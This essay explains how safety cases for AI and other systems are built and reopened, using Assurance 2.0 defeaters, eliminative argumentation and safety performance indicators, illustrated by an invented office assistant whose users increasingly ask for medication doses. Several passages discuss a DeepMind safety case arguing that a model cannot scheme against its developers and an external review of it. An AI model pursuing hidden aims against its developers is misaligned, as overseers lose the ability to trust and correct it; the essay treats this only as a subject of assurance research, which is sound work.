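# New patterns of AI use as challenges to a safety case

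## What a safety case assumes about how a system is used

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that before safety cases, energy, petrochemical and transport companies traditionally showed that a product was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Under a safety case, reviewers assume the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

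Typically the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws, and a board or regulator decides whether to accept it. The recorded decision to accept it is called the sign-off. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, although Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet write a full and correct one for the most capable models. Uses of the system that the developer did not foresee pose a particular problem for an accepted case.

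### How claims, arguments and evidence fit together

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. The top claim is the overall conclusion, and subclaims support it. The lowest subclaims rest on evidence, such as test results, reviews and measurements. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence establishes the lowest subclaims, and why those together establish the top claim.

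*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example from software testing. A developer supports the claim that a test process is sound with three subclaims: the oracle (the means of judging whether each test came out right) is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. Even if all three are true, the conclusion does not follow, because something else might spoil the tests. The developer must add that nothing else threatens the soundness of the testing. Bloomfield and Rushby call this extra statement a side claim. It justifies the step from the subclaims to the claim they support, and it needs its own evidence.

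Evidence can be perfectly genuine and still support nothing. In the same example the developer has checked the oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed a little. The check would have come out well whether or not the oracle can judge the new requirements. One measure of this that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how likely it would be if c were false:

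(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is positive for strong evidence and negative for counterevidence. It is zero for the changed requirements because the two likelihoods are equal. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula. They think asking the question informally provides most of the benefit.

### Where assumptions about use sit

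A usage premise is any assumption, side claim or scope statement in a safety case about who uses the system, what they use it for, how they use it, or how often.

A safety case's most visible assumptions about use are in its stated scope, which sets the conditions under which the case holds. For Buhl and colleagues, the scope covers the system itself, who can get access to it, how long the case remains valid and which uses are excluded. They give medical diagnosis as an example of an excluded use. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, writes that engineers usually argue that a system is safe for its intended use under stated environmental conditions, leaving aside contrived scenarios for which nobody designed it.

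*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a top claim for US defence systems that applies only "while operating within its defined scope". If a user asks such a system for something outside that scope, the top claim stays true because it never covered the request. Buhl and colleagues say in a footnote that the developer may have to explain how it will prevent excluded uses. That seems right, because an exclusion that nobody enforces keeps the claim true without protecting the user.

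Other usage premises are explicit assumptions, which the developer writes down and takes as given, without supporting evidence. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows each branch of a finished argument to end in evidence, an assumption or a residual risk (a doubt that someone has knowingly accepted). An assumption can carry an expiry condition. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for a frontier model, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and tooling, and has to prepare a new case once the model has used up that margin. A developer could write the same kind of condition for usage, requiring a new case if people make some type of request more often than a set limit.

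Side claims are the easiest to overlook. A developer who tests ten thousand conversations and draws a conclusion about millions relies on the side claim that the tested conversations represent real ones, even if nobody wrote it down. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a format for recording challenges to safety cases, and lists a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim as one ground for a challenge. The format also records beliefs about how representative the data are separately from assumptions about the system, so that reviewers can reassess the argument if the context changes.

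Google DeepMind's safety case argued that a model was unable to scheme (to pursue hidden aims against its developers). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the evaluations observed behaviour on specific tasks, while the safety case claimed that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. The reviewers also found it unclear what counted as part of the tested system, and what tools and accumulated context the model might have in deployment.

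### Dangers in the system and flaws in the argument

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition of the system or its use that could lead to harm. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a British standard for military contractors, defines hazards broadly enough to include items, events, activities and situations. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Engineers record known hazards, their risks and the measures against them in a hazard log. The ministry's *Hazard Log* guidance treats the log as a "live" document, which staff should review regularly so that they can build robust arguments in the safety case.

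Bloomfield and Rushby compare hazards with defeaters, their word for reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. They want developers to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and to document the search as carefully. The comparison is useful but can mislead, because a hazard can injure someone, while a defeater shows only that the grounds for confidence are worse than they looked. In the testing example, the oracle and the software may both be flawless, but the argument is still broken because it leaves the claim unsupported.

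A system can also be hazardous without there being a flaw in its safety case. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, as Feakins and colleagues point out, but its safety case can still be sound if the argument accounts for that risk. Engineers deal with a hazard by changing the system or limiting the consequences, whereas a flaw in the argument calls for better evidence or a more modest claim. A single observation can reveal both a hazard and a flaw in the argument, and people then disagree about which one they are looking at.

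### An invented example: the office assistant

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for office work, such as drafting letters, summarising meetings and repairing spreadsheets. The top claim of its safety case is that the assistant poses no unacceptable risk to its users. Three subclaims support it:

- Harmful replies are rare in tested use.
- Tested use represents real use.
- The company acts on reported harm in time.

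The claim that tested use represents real use serves as a side claim, because it justifies applying the test results to real use. The safety case lists it as a separate subclaim, so reviewers will at least see it. It depends on the premise that users ask for a medication dose in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations. Because of that premise, the company never tested dosing.

Let r be the rate of harmful replies in the tested uses and p the share of conversations that ask for a dose. Even if every reply about a dose were harmful, the overall rate could not exceed (1 − p)r + p, which is at most r + p. With p at 1 in 1,000, these untested requests add at most one harmful conversation per thousand, and the company accepted that risk.

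But the allowance grows in proportion to the share of conversations that ask for a dose. If that share were 1 in 200, the allowance would be five per thousand. The calculation also gives every conversation equal weight, so a dangerous dose of a blood thinner counts the same as an insulting letter. To justify leaving dosing out of the tests because dosing questions are rare, the company must also assume something about how much harm a wrong answer could do.

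Some months after release, monitoring suggests that requests for doses are growing. No user has reported harm. The company does not yet know whether their share has passed 1 in 1,000, or how well the assistant answers them.

### Why general-purpose AI makes such premises fragile

The premise may have been accurate at sign-off. Arguing from intended use works well when a system has a short list of intended uses, but general-purpose AI has no such list. Buhl and colleagues observe that developers have so far released frontier systems widely for open-ended use, which makes it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. They warn that new risks may emerge after release as people use a system in unexpected ways, and that real-world information may invalidate the developer's risk assessment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that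 traditional safety cases rely on a full list of hazards before operation, which is infeasible for AI because some capabilities and risks come to light only once testing resembles deployment.

Microsoft's data on its Copilot assistant show how much people can come to use a general assistant for health questions. An analysis of 37.5 million conversations from 2025, reported by GeekWire (2025), found that health was the leading topic on phones at all hours, while desktop use centred on work and technical questions during business hours. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. Multiplying out the paper's percentages gives roughly 2 in every 100 health conversations for two topic groups that cover medication questions from people asking about particular symptoms or conditions, though one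 group also includes supplements and other treatments. About 8 in 100 more asked in general terms how treatments, medications or procedures work.

These figures do not measure how often users ask an office assistant about doses, because the researchers excluded enterprise accounts, looked at a single month and did not count requests for doses separately. But they do show how hard it would be to check the company's premise. A question about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may come from idle curiosity or from a patient worried about a prescription, and the study's classifier files ambiguous questions under general education. The true share of personal questions may therefore be higher than reported, and an undercount could make a premise such as "at most 1 in 1,000" appear true when it is false.

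Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found that one in seven questions about symptoms and conditions concerned someone other than the person typing, such as a child or an ageing parent. The office assistant's top claim is about risk to its users, so, read literally, it does not cover a toddler whose father asked about a dose of medicine.

Testing before release might not have helped much. Suppose the company took its test conversations from a pilot in which office staff used the assistant at their desks for a few weeks. Those conversations would probably have looked much the same whether or not people later asked the assistant about their prescriptions. So on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, the pilot is weak evidence that tested use represents use after release.

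A developer can respond by narrowing the case. Buhl and colleagues suggest writing cases for specific applications instead of for general release, but they also note that developers have a commercial interest in a wide scope and that society benefits from more of the useful applications. Narrowing the case also doesn't change what people can type, and an assistant meant to answer questions about invoices will usually answer one about ibuprofen too.

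### Should the discovery reopen the case?

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the evidence for a system come with a statement of which observations require the developer to restrict the system or validate it again. The office assistant's safety case has no such statement, so the company has to work out after the fact what the growth in dosing requests means. It has to decide whether to formally reopen the case, which would mean that the earlier sign-off is no longer sufficient on its own, and what evidence and whose approval it would need to close the case again.

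Under Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, confidence in a safety case is justified only if no credible new information would change the judgement, so an unanswered doubt about dosing is enough to reopen the case. Another approach, for which Buhl and colleagues draw on the safety engineer Philip Koopman, is to tie each claim to a measurement and reopen the case when the measurement shows that the claim no longer holds. Feakins and colleagues defend the principle that risk management underpins the safety case. On this view, engineers enter dosing in the hazard log, assess and control the risk, and revise the argument if the new use materially undermines it. Sceptics such as Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubt that reopening the case would settle much, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for any model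 capable enough to be dangerous.

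## The view that any unanswered doubt reopens the case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls and nuclear power stations. They observe that the steps of a safety argument often make the next claim likely without guaranteeing it. They want developers to use steps that guarantee the next claim wherever they can, and to admit the gap where they can't. Under this standard, a finished case reopens as soon as someone raises a relevant doubt that nobody has answered.

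### What indefeasible confidence requires

The standard comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, call confidence in a safety case indefeasible when its developers have addressed every doubt they identified and are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Developers can fall short because they don't know about a doubt, or because they know about one and have not consciously dealt with it. The company that sells the office assistant has now fallen short in the second way, because it knows that requests for medication doses seem to be growing and has not decided what to make of that.

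Developers can have indefeasible confidence without being certain. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows them to leave a doubt unresolved if they have examined it and are confident that it will not change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby sometimes put numbers on confidence, but only once an argument is logically sound, so a high score cannot outweigh an open doubt.

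A good reason to be this strict is that people stop looking for faults in systems they already trust. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, give the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company could make the same mistake after its product has run for only a few months without a reported injury.

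Strictness also makes disagreements easier to settle. Bloomfield and Rushby say that strict steps leave doubts "nowhere to hide". Suppose three subclaims merely suggest that a system is safe, and a reviewer finds a flaw in one of them. The developer can reply that the other two are enough, and it is hard to tell who is right. If the argument needs all three to guarantee the conclusion, the flaw leaves the conclusion unsupported, and the developer has to fix it.

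### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

Bloomfield and Rushby take the idea of a defeater from the philosopher John Pollock, who studied how people reasonably draw conclusions and then withdraw them when they learn more. In 1987, Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a conclusion may not follow even if its premises are true. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University later added undermining defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the evidence.

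*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) illustrates the difference between rebutting, undermining and undercutting doubts with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Discovering that Tweety is a penguin rebuts the conclusion. Discovering that Tweety is really a bat undermines the premise. Discovering that Tweety is a chick of a species that flies undercuts the argument, because the premise is still true but the conclusion is now uncertain.

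Their engineering example is closer to the office assistant. A manufacturer wants to show that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous, and offers logs in which no user made an error. Goodenough and colleagues point out that the conclusion might not follow, because there may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity, or the users or conditions of use may have been atypical. These are all undercutting defeaters, and in the worked example the doubts about users and conditions remain unanswered.

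The doubt about dosing is undercutting too. The company's test results can be accurate and still provide little evidence about kinds of conversation it never tested. If the company found that it had tested the wrong version of the assistant, that would undermine the evidence. Evidence that the assistant regularly recommends dangerous doses would rebut the top claim. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives the presence of a hazard as an example of why a safety claim can't be true.

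Goodenough and colleagues base their method, eliminative argumentation, on defeaters. Following an idea Francis Bacon put forward in 1620, they hold that a claim is justified only to the extent that people have eliminated the reasons for doubting it. They express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the total. In the keypad example, the manufacturer has eliminated four of six doubts, which they write as 4|6 and read as "4 out of 6". This is not a probability, and they care mostly about the two remaining doubts.

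On this view, a successful test adds confidence only when engineers know which doubt it eliminates. A million harmless conversations about spreadsheets would therefore do nothing for the company's confidence about dosing. The software company BlackBerry QNX reports that it used this method, eliminative induction, for the 2018 certification of its operating system. It thinks that doubting the structure of an argument as well as its evidence makes for a more honest case.

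### How a doubt changes the status of a claim

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give rules for identifying which parts of an argument a defeater calls into question. A developer or reviewer first attaches a doubt to a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. The doubt can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Whoever investigates it refines it into a more specific defeater and develops an argument that either confirms or refutes that defeater.

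Most defeaters are exploratory, meaning they call something into question without exactly contradicting it. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it targets, and that claim must have no argument supporting it. Engineers can use exact defeaters to build eliminative arguments in Assurance 2.0. For example, they can attach the defeater "the system is unsafe" to the claim that the system is safe, and then try to refute the defeater.

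Every claim and every defeater has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported when the argument does not establish it. In simplified form, the rules are:

- An assumption counts as true, and any other claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- Evidence that strongly favours a claim makes it true, evidence that strongly contradicts it makes it false, and weak evidence leaves it unsupported.
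- A claim that rests on other claims is true if all of them are true, including any side claim. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- If an exploratory defeater is false, it has no effect. If it is true or unsupported, the claim it challenges becomes unsupported, whatever other support that claim has.
- If an exact defeater is true, its target is false, and if it is false, its target is true. If it is unsupported, so is its target.

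A false subclaim therefore makes the claim above it unsupported, and never false. Each step of the argument has the form:

(side claim and subclaims) → parent claim

The conclusion follows if every premise is true, but it may still be true if a premise is false. Inferring that the conclusion is false because a premise is false is a mistake that logicians call denying the antecedent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a dry day does not prove that the street is dry, because someone may have washed it. Likewise, if tested use does not represent real use, the office assistant may still be safe. It may refuse to recommend doses, or it may answer such questions well. The company has lost its reason for believing that the assistant is safe, but it has not found out that the assistant is dangerous.

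Whether that difference matters to an approval depends on the wording of the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues point out in a footnote that if the top claim is "the system is safe", then "unsupported" means that the developers have more work to do. If the top claim is instead that the argument shows the system to be safe, "unsupported" is as bad as "false". A sign-off seems closer to the second kind of claim, since the people who sign usually can't check the system's safety except through the argument. So the doubt about dosing does show that the argument they accepted no longer establishes that the assistant is safe, although it doesn't show that the assistant is unsafe.

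### The rules and the office assistant

The company's reviewers accepted all three claims beneath the top claim at sign-off. An analyst then sees the monitoring data and records a doubt about the claim that tested use represents real use, because people may now be asking for doses in more than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The other two claims remain true.

| What has happened | The defeater | "Tested use represents real use" | Top claim | The case |
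|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers sign off | None | True | True | Closed |
| The analyst records a doubt | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Open |
| The company confirms the doubt | True | Unsupported | Unsupported | Open |
| The company refutes the doubt | False | True | True | Closed |
| The company revises the case so that the doubt no longer applies | Kept only as a comment | True | True | Closed |
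| The company accepts the doubt as a residual risk | Treated as false | True | True | Closed |

Under Assurance 2.0, recording a doubt has the same effect on the top claim as confirming it, so a company that delays investigating leaves its case open. This is probably the best feature of the method for a product already on sale. If only confirmed problems could reopen a case, a company that wanted to keep its case closed would have a reason not to investigate.

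The analyst could have been more precise by targeting the premise that at most 1 in 1,000 conversations ask for a dose. This premise is an assumption that nothing else in the case supports, so it can have an exact defeater, which is that more than 1 in 1,000 conversations ask for a dose. If the company confirms that, the premise is false. But the top claim and the claim that tested use represents real use only become unsupported, not false, because the company might still find another way to show that it can learn enough about real use from its tests.

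### Three ways to close the case again

The company can try to refute the defeater. It might count the requests more carefully and find that they are still below 1 in 1,000, perhaps because the monitoring software had included questions about doses of fertiliser. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that answering "not A" with "not not A", which only reasserts the original claim, achieves nothing, so the company has to raise a different point, for instance by challenging a step in the argument for the defeater.

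A partial answer is not enough either. In an example from the same report, an electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A reviewer objects that any of these might soon fail. The electrician can show that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but the objection still stands for the switch and the wiring. The light might be good, but the top claim is still unsupported. A company facing a doubt about medication in general would be in the same position if it showed only that its assistant handles questions about paracetamol well.

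If the count shows the share has risen to 1 in 200, the company has sustained the defeater and must change the argument, the assistant or both. It could test how well the assistant answers dosing questions and base the argument on the results. It could also make the assistant refuse such questions, or add a monitor that catches dangerous answers before users see them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping the old defeater in the file, with a note on how the developers dealt with it, because later reviewers may have the same worry.

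Some repairs are smaller. Developers can sometimes fix a missing assumption by writing it down and supplying evidence for it, which leaves the rest of the argument intact. When the company left dosing out of its tests, it relied on an unstated assumption about how much harm a wrong dose could do. Bloomfield and Rushby use Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for assumptions that people don't realize they are making, and regard them as a significant source of error.

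The remaining option is to accept the doubt as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example is a system designed to withstand two faults. A third fault is always possible, but historical experience may show that withstanding two is sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to accept such a doubt after considering how likely they are to be wrong and how bad the worst consequences would be. A doubt whose risk is above the threshold for concern is "significant", and developers have to eliminate or reduce it. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold on its own, but the risks add up, so ten minor doubts might be acceptable but a hundred might not be. At the final assessment, the only doubts left should be negligible ones and minor ones whose combined risk is acceptable.

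The company made a decision like this at sign-off, when it accepted the risk from untested dosing requests. With those requests at a share of 1 in 200, that risk could be five times as large. A wrong answer about a blood thinner could kill someone. The historical record supports the designers in the example of the two faults, but here it counts against treating the doubt as residual. So the company could hardly call the doubt residual without finding out how the assistant answers these requests.

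Accepting a doubt also requires reasons. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters to its argument that a model was unable to scheme, and maintained that the safety case would hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* assumes that DeepMind regarded these as acceptable residual risks, but objects that DeepMind neither quantified them nor explained why they were acceptable.

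### Does this apply to a system already in use?

Bloomfield and colleagues describe defeaters as "a transient phenomenon", active only while developers build a case or assessors explore it. By the time a case is finished, every defeater should have been refuted, dealt with by revising the case, or accepted as a residual risk. They did not write their rules for approved systems in public use, so anyone who applies the rules months after sign-off is extending the method and has to justify doing so.

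The definition of indefeasible confidence provides a good argument for this view. It requires that no credible new information would change the decision, and it doesn't set a date after which new information stops counting. Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to explain whether their assumptions "are and will continue to be valid", and an assumption about how people use a product is an obvious example of one that may not remain valid.

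Their account of how regulators come to trust airliners supports the same conclusion. At first, it is enough to be confident about the first few aircraft for the first few months, rather than the whole fleet for its whole life. Each uneventful month then justifies confidence in a longer period. Experience after release is therefore part of the argument from the start, and a developer who treats uneventful months as evidence for a system can't reasonably ignore unexpected uses that count against it.

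Goodenough and colleagues, who invented eliminative argumentation, say more explicitly that a safety case is always subject to revision when someone discovers additional information. Diemert and colleagues regard a case as valid at a particular point in time, and expect later data from the field to strengthen or weaken it. They also say that reports of misbehaviour in field trials can make a recorded doubt more credible.

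AI has a partial precedent as well. After DeepMind published its safety case, the reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to it and concluded that the unresolved defeaters left it incomplete. They also recommended that the case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it decided to deploy the model, so this is not an example of a reopened approval.

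The extension doesn't settle what an open case requires in practice. During development, it means that the engineers have more work to do before release, but after release people have come to rely on the product, and withdrawing it may harm them. The rules identify which claims are in doubt, but they don't determine whether the company must suspend the assistant, restrict it or carry on as before while it investigates. It seems right that the doubt about dosing opens the case, but justifying any particular action takes a further argument.

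General-purpose AI raises a harder problem. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that developers understand almost completely how their system works. They warn that it may be infeasible to work out after the fact why a machine-learning system is safe, because such systems lack the kind of design that could provide the reasons. If that is true of the office assistant, its safety case should never have counted as closed, and the growth in dosing requests only adds another doubt.

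### Could trivial doubts keep a case open for ever?

Under the propagation rules, a single vague doubt is enough to make the top claim unsupported. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments (2026)* observes that such qualitative defeaters either refute their target or leave it unchanged. In Assurance 2.0 the target usually becomes unsupported instead of refuted, but one odd complaint from a user would still change the top claim's status in the same way as a well-measured fivefold rise in dosing requests. People will find hundreds of new uses for a general-purpose assistant, and a determined critic could raise a doubt about each one.

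The rules also put developers at a disadvantage if they offer more than one argument for the same claim. Bloomfield and colleagues require every argument to succeed, because otherwise developers could complete the first and neglect the second. Suppose the company also argues that a reliable filter stops all dangerous medical advice. A doubt about the tests would make the top claim unsupported, even if nobody doubted the filter. The company could restructure the case to rely on the filter alone, but it's strange that offering a second good argument makes a case easier to reopen.

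Bloomfield and colleagues' main reply is that a person has to judge whether a defeater affects the credibility or relevance of its target. Software applies the rules only after that judgement. Learning that people ask the office assistant for horoscopes gives no reason to doubt that the assistant is safe if the answers can't plausibly hurt anyone.

Goodenough and colleagues admit that there is always room for another doubt, and that most people find this disturbing at first. In practice, they say, engineers stop when no further doubt is credible. Diemert and colleagues add that real systems almost always have some doubt that nobody can resolve, so demanding that none remain would be impractical. Developers can accept small doubts as residual risks, with a short explanation, and close the case.

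Investigating doubts takes time. The external review of DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, and covered only one round of comments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests ranking defeaters by how much each could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much effort it would take to resolve. The doubt about dosing would rank high, because it threatens a claim the whole argument depends on and the company can begin to check it by counting requests. But ranking only helps the company decide where to start, and the case stays open until someone has dealt with the lowest-ranked doubts too.

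These replies show that Assurance 2.0 does not have to keep every case open for ever. But they rely heavily on whoever decides which doubts are credible. If that person works for the developer, the kind of complacency that ruined the Nimrod safety case can lead them to dismiss a doubt before anyone has written it down. It would help to record each doubt before dismissing it, even if the dismissal is only two sentences long. Assurance 2.0 keeps refuted defeaters as comments, so a later reviewer could see what the company had dismissed and why, including doubts that might otherwise have been ruled out in a meeting and left no record.

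Other methods leave more to judgement. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety arguments, has no separate value for unsupported claims, and its standard treats the spread of a defeater's effects as "a matter for expert judgement". Experts can therefore avoid reopening a case over a trivial doubt, but they can also decide that a serious doubt makes no difference. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their own rule is also open to dispute. Someone could argue, for instance, that a doubt near the top of an argument should also count against the claims below it.

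Their colleague Shankar objects to putting the back-and-forth into the case at all: "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". A brief gives the reader the finished argument, without every objection its writers considered. Bloomfield and colleagues have some sympathy with this, and their software can hide the defeaters. But they think reviewers may want to know whether the developers considered other points of view, and may want to look up doubts of their own.

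Shankar's remark is about how to present an argument, and doesn't give the company a reason to leave its case unchanged. Even if the case is a brief, it states that people ask for doses in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations. Once the company has good reason to doubt that figure, it should stop relying on the brief until it has checked the figure, and write a new brief if the figure is wrong.

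## The view that a measured breach of a claim reopens the case

Engineers who work on self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft often prefer to reopen a safety case on the basis of measurements rather than anyone's doubts. Before release, the developer decides which measurements would show that a claim in the case has failed, and sets a limit for each. If a measurement crosses its limit, the developer has to revisit the case.

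Ewen Denney, Ibrahim Habli and Ganesh Pai proposed "dynamic" safety cases along these lines in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional attitude that developers should not update an argument often, and that an argument was invalid to begin with if it needs updating after the system enters service. If they hold this view, developers have a reason to put off revising a case, because doing so means admitting a mistake. NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) quotes Denney as wanting "an active document" that engineers update as they learn more about the hazards and how well their safeguards work.

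In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli divides the work into four activities: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. Developers identify where the argument is uncertain and choose something measurable for each uncertainty. They collect the data, check them against thresholds, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both. Software can make some of these changes. In one of Habli's examples, when traffic density exceeds a certain level, software removes the part of the argument that assumes density is below that level. In another, it gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim drops too low.

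### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to monitor their safety cases with safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain that an indicator needs a metric, a threshold and a claim from the safety case. The metric has to come from measurement, not theory. If the measured value is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false.

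Many useful measurements don't meet this definition. Passengers care how smoothly a car takes corners, but a smoothness score is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it. A camera's 1% rate of missed objects is not an indicator either, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the car's other sensors.

An indicator also differs from a monitor that shuts a vehicle down. Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident might be the one allowed, so engineers need the whole fleet's history to know whether the claim has failed. Bloomfield and colleagues mention run-time monitors as a possible repair. Once a defeater has revealed a flaw in the system, a monitor can detect the hazardous condition and mask it.

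*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes, from leading indicators, which give warning before anyone is hurt. Under UL 4600, developers may not rely on lagging indicators alone. For the office assistant, reports of poisoning would be a lagging indicator, and the share of conversations in which a user asks for a dose would be a leading one.

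### From claim to repair

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive indicators from the safety argument, because they think developers otherwise rely on engineering judgement or whatever data are available. For each element of the argument, they ask what could happen in operation that would defeat it. They then specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value should trigger action.

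One of their examples is the claim that a self-driving car's object detector meets a safety requirement. Test results partly support this claim. The metric is the number of pedestrians the detector misses per 1,000 miles across the fleet, and the threshold is 10% above the rate in the tests.

Suppose the detector missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in the tests and the requirement allows 3. The threshold is then 2.2, and a fleet that misses 2.4 has breached it while still meeting the requirement. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy intend this, because they want a warning before the detector fails the requirement. But on Koopman and Kane's definition a breach makes the claim false, so this indicator should be attached to a narrower claim, that the detector performs about as well on the road as it did in the tests. Developers who attach it to the claim that the detector meets the requirement will treat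 an early warning as proof of failure.

After a breach, the developer looks for its cause and the parts of the safety case it affects. The roads may differ from those in the tests, a component may be performing worse than expected, or someone may have chosen a bad threshold. The problem may affect every car or only those in one region. Ratiu and colleagues call for a root cause analysis of every breach, because the developer can't choose an adequate response without one.

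If the detector performs poorly in low winter sun, for example, the developer could keep the cars off the road at those hours, retrain the detector and update the safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also allow the developer to rebut the breach, perhaps by showing that other sensors detect the pedestrians the detector misses. They suggest recording the rebuttal in the argument.

The office assistant's dosing premise is easy to turn into an indicator, because it already contains a number:

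| Step | The dosing indicator |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 in 1,000 conversations ask for a medication dose |
| Metric | Dose requests in the latest million conversations |
| Threshold | 1,000, with an early warning at 500 |
| Breach | The company counts 5,000 requests, so the premise is false and the claim that tested use represents real use is unsupported |
| Root cause | A chain of care homes has bought the assistant for its staff |
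| Repair | The company tests the assistant on the care staff's questions, rewrites the premise, and sets a limit on the rate of dangerous answers |

A different repair could require a different indicator. If the company made the assistant refuse to recommend doses, people might keep asking for them, so the company would have to measure how often the assistant recommends doses instead of how often people request them.

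The company should not raise the limit to 1 in 100 just because requests have grown. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) similarly argue that when operators have relaxed a safeguard, engineers should keep counting failures by the original definition. Otherwise the change that created the risk would also remove the evidence of it.

### What a breach settles

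The main advantage of a threshold is that people agree on it before they know who will benefit. A manager who wants to keep selling the assistant can dismiss a doubt about dosing as not credible, but when there is an indicator, the manager and the critic have to accept the same count, apart from any sampling or classifier error. Trivial doubts are also less likely to reopen the case, since uses such as asking for horoscopes don't breach the threshold.

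Measurement can also be fast. If the assistant handles a million conversations a day, the company could notice a fivefold rise in dosing requests within a day or so, whereas it might take months for anyone to connect an injury to the assistant's advice.

But a breach doesn't settle how much the risk has changed. Denney and Pai give the example of an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway. When its machine-learning vision system becomes unreliable, a safeguard is supposed to disengage it. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, and its indicator allows 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. The operators then relax the safeguard to get more aircraft through, and it fails 4 times in 10. Denney and Pai combine the two records to estimate how reliable the safeguard is:

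before: 24 / 32 = 0.75

after: (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 0.71

They also update their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The estimated chance that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 but stays in the same risk category. They conclude that the change may be acceptably safe, although the indicator has been breached.

If the operators then also relax the emergency braking, the estimate rises to 24 in 100,000, which exceeds the approved level even if no aircraft has ever left the runway. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, in which people loosen safeguards a little at a time and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. So a company that considers each small breach separately and dismisses it could end up with an unsafe system.

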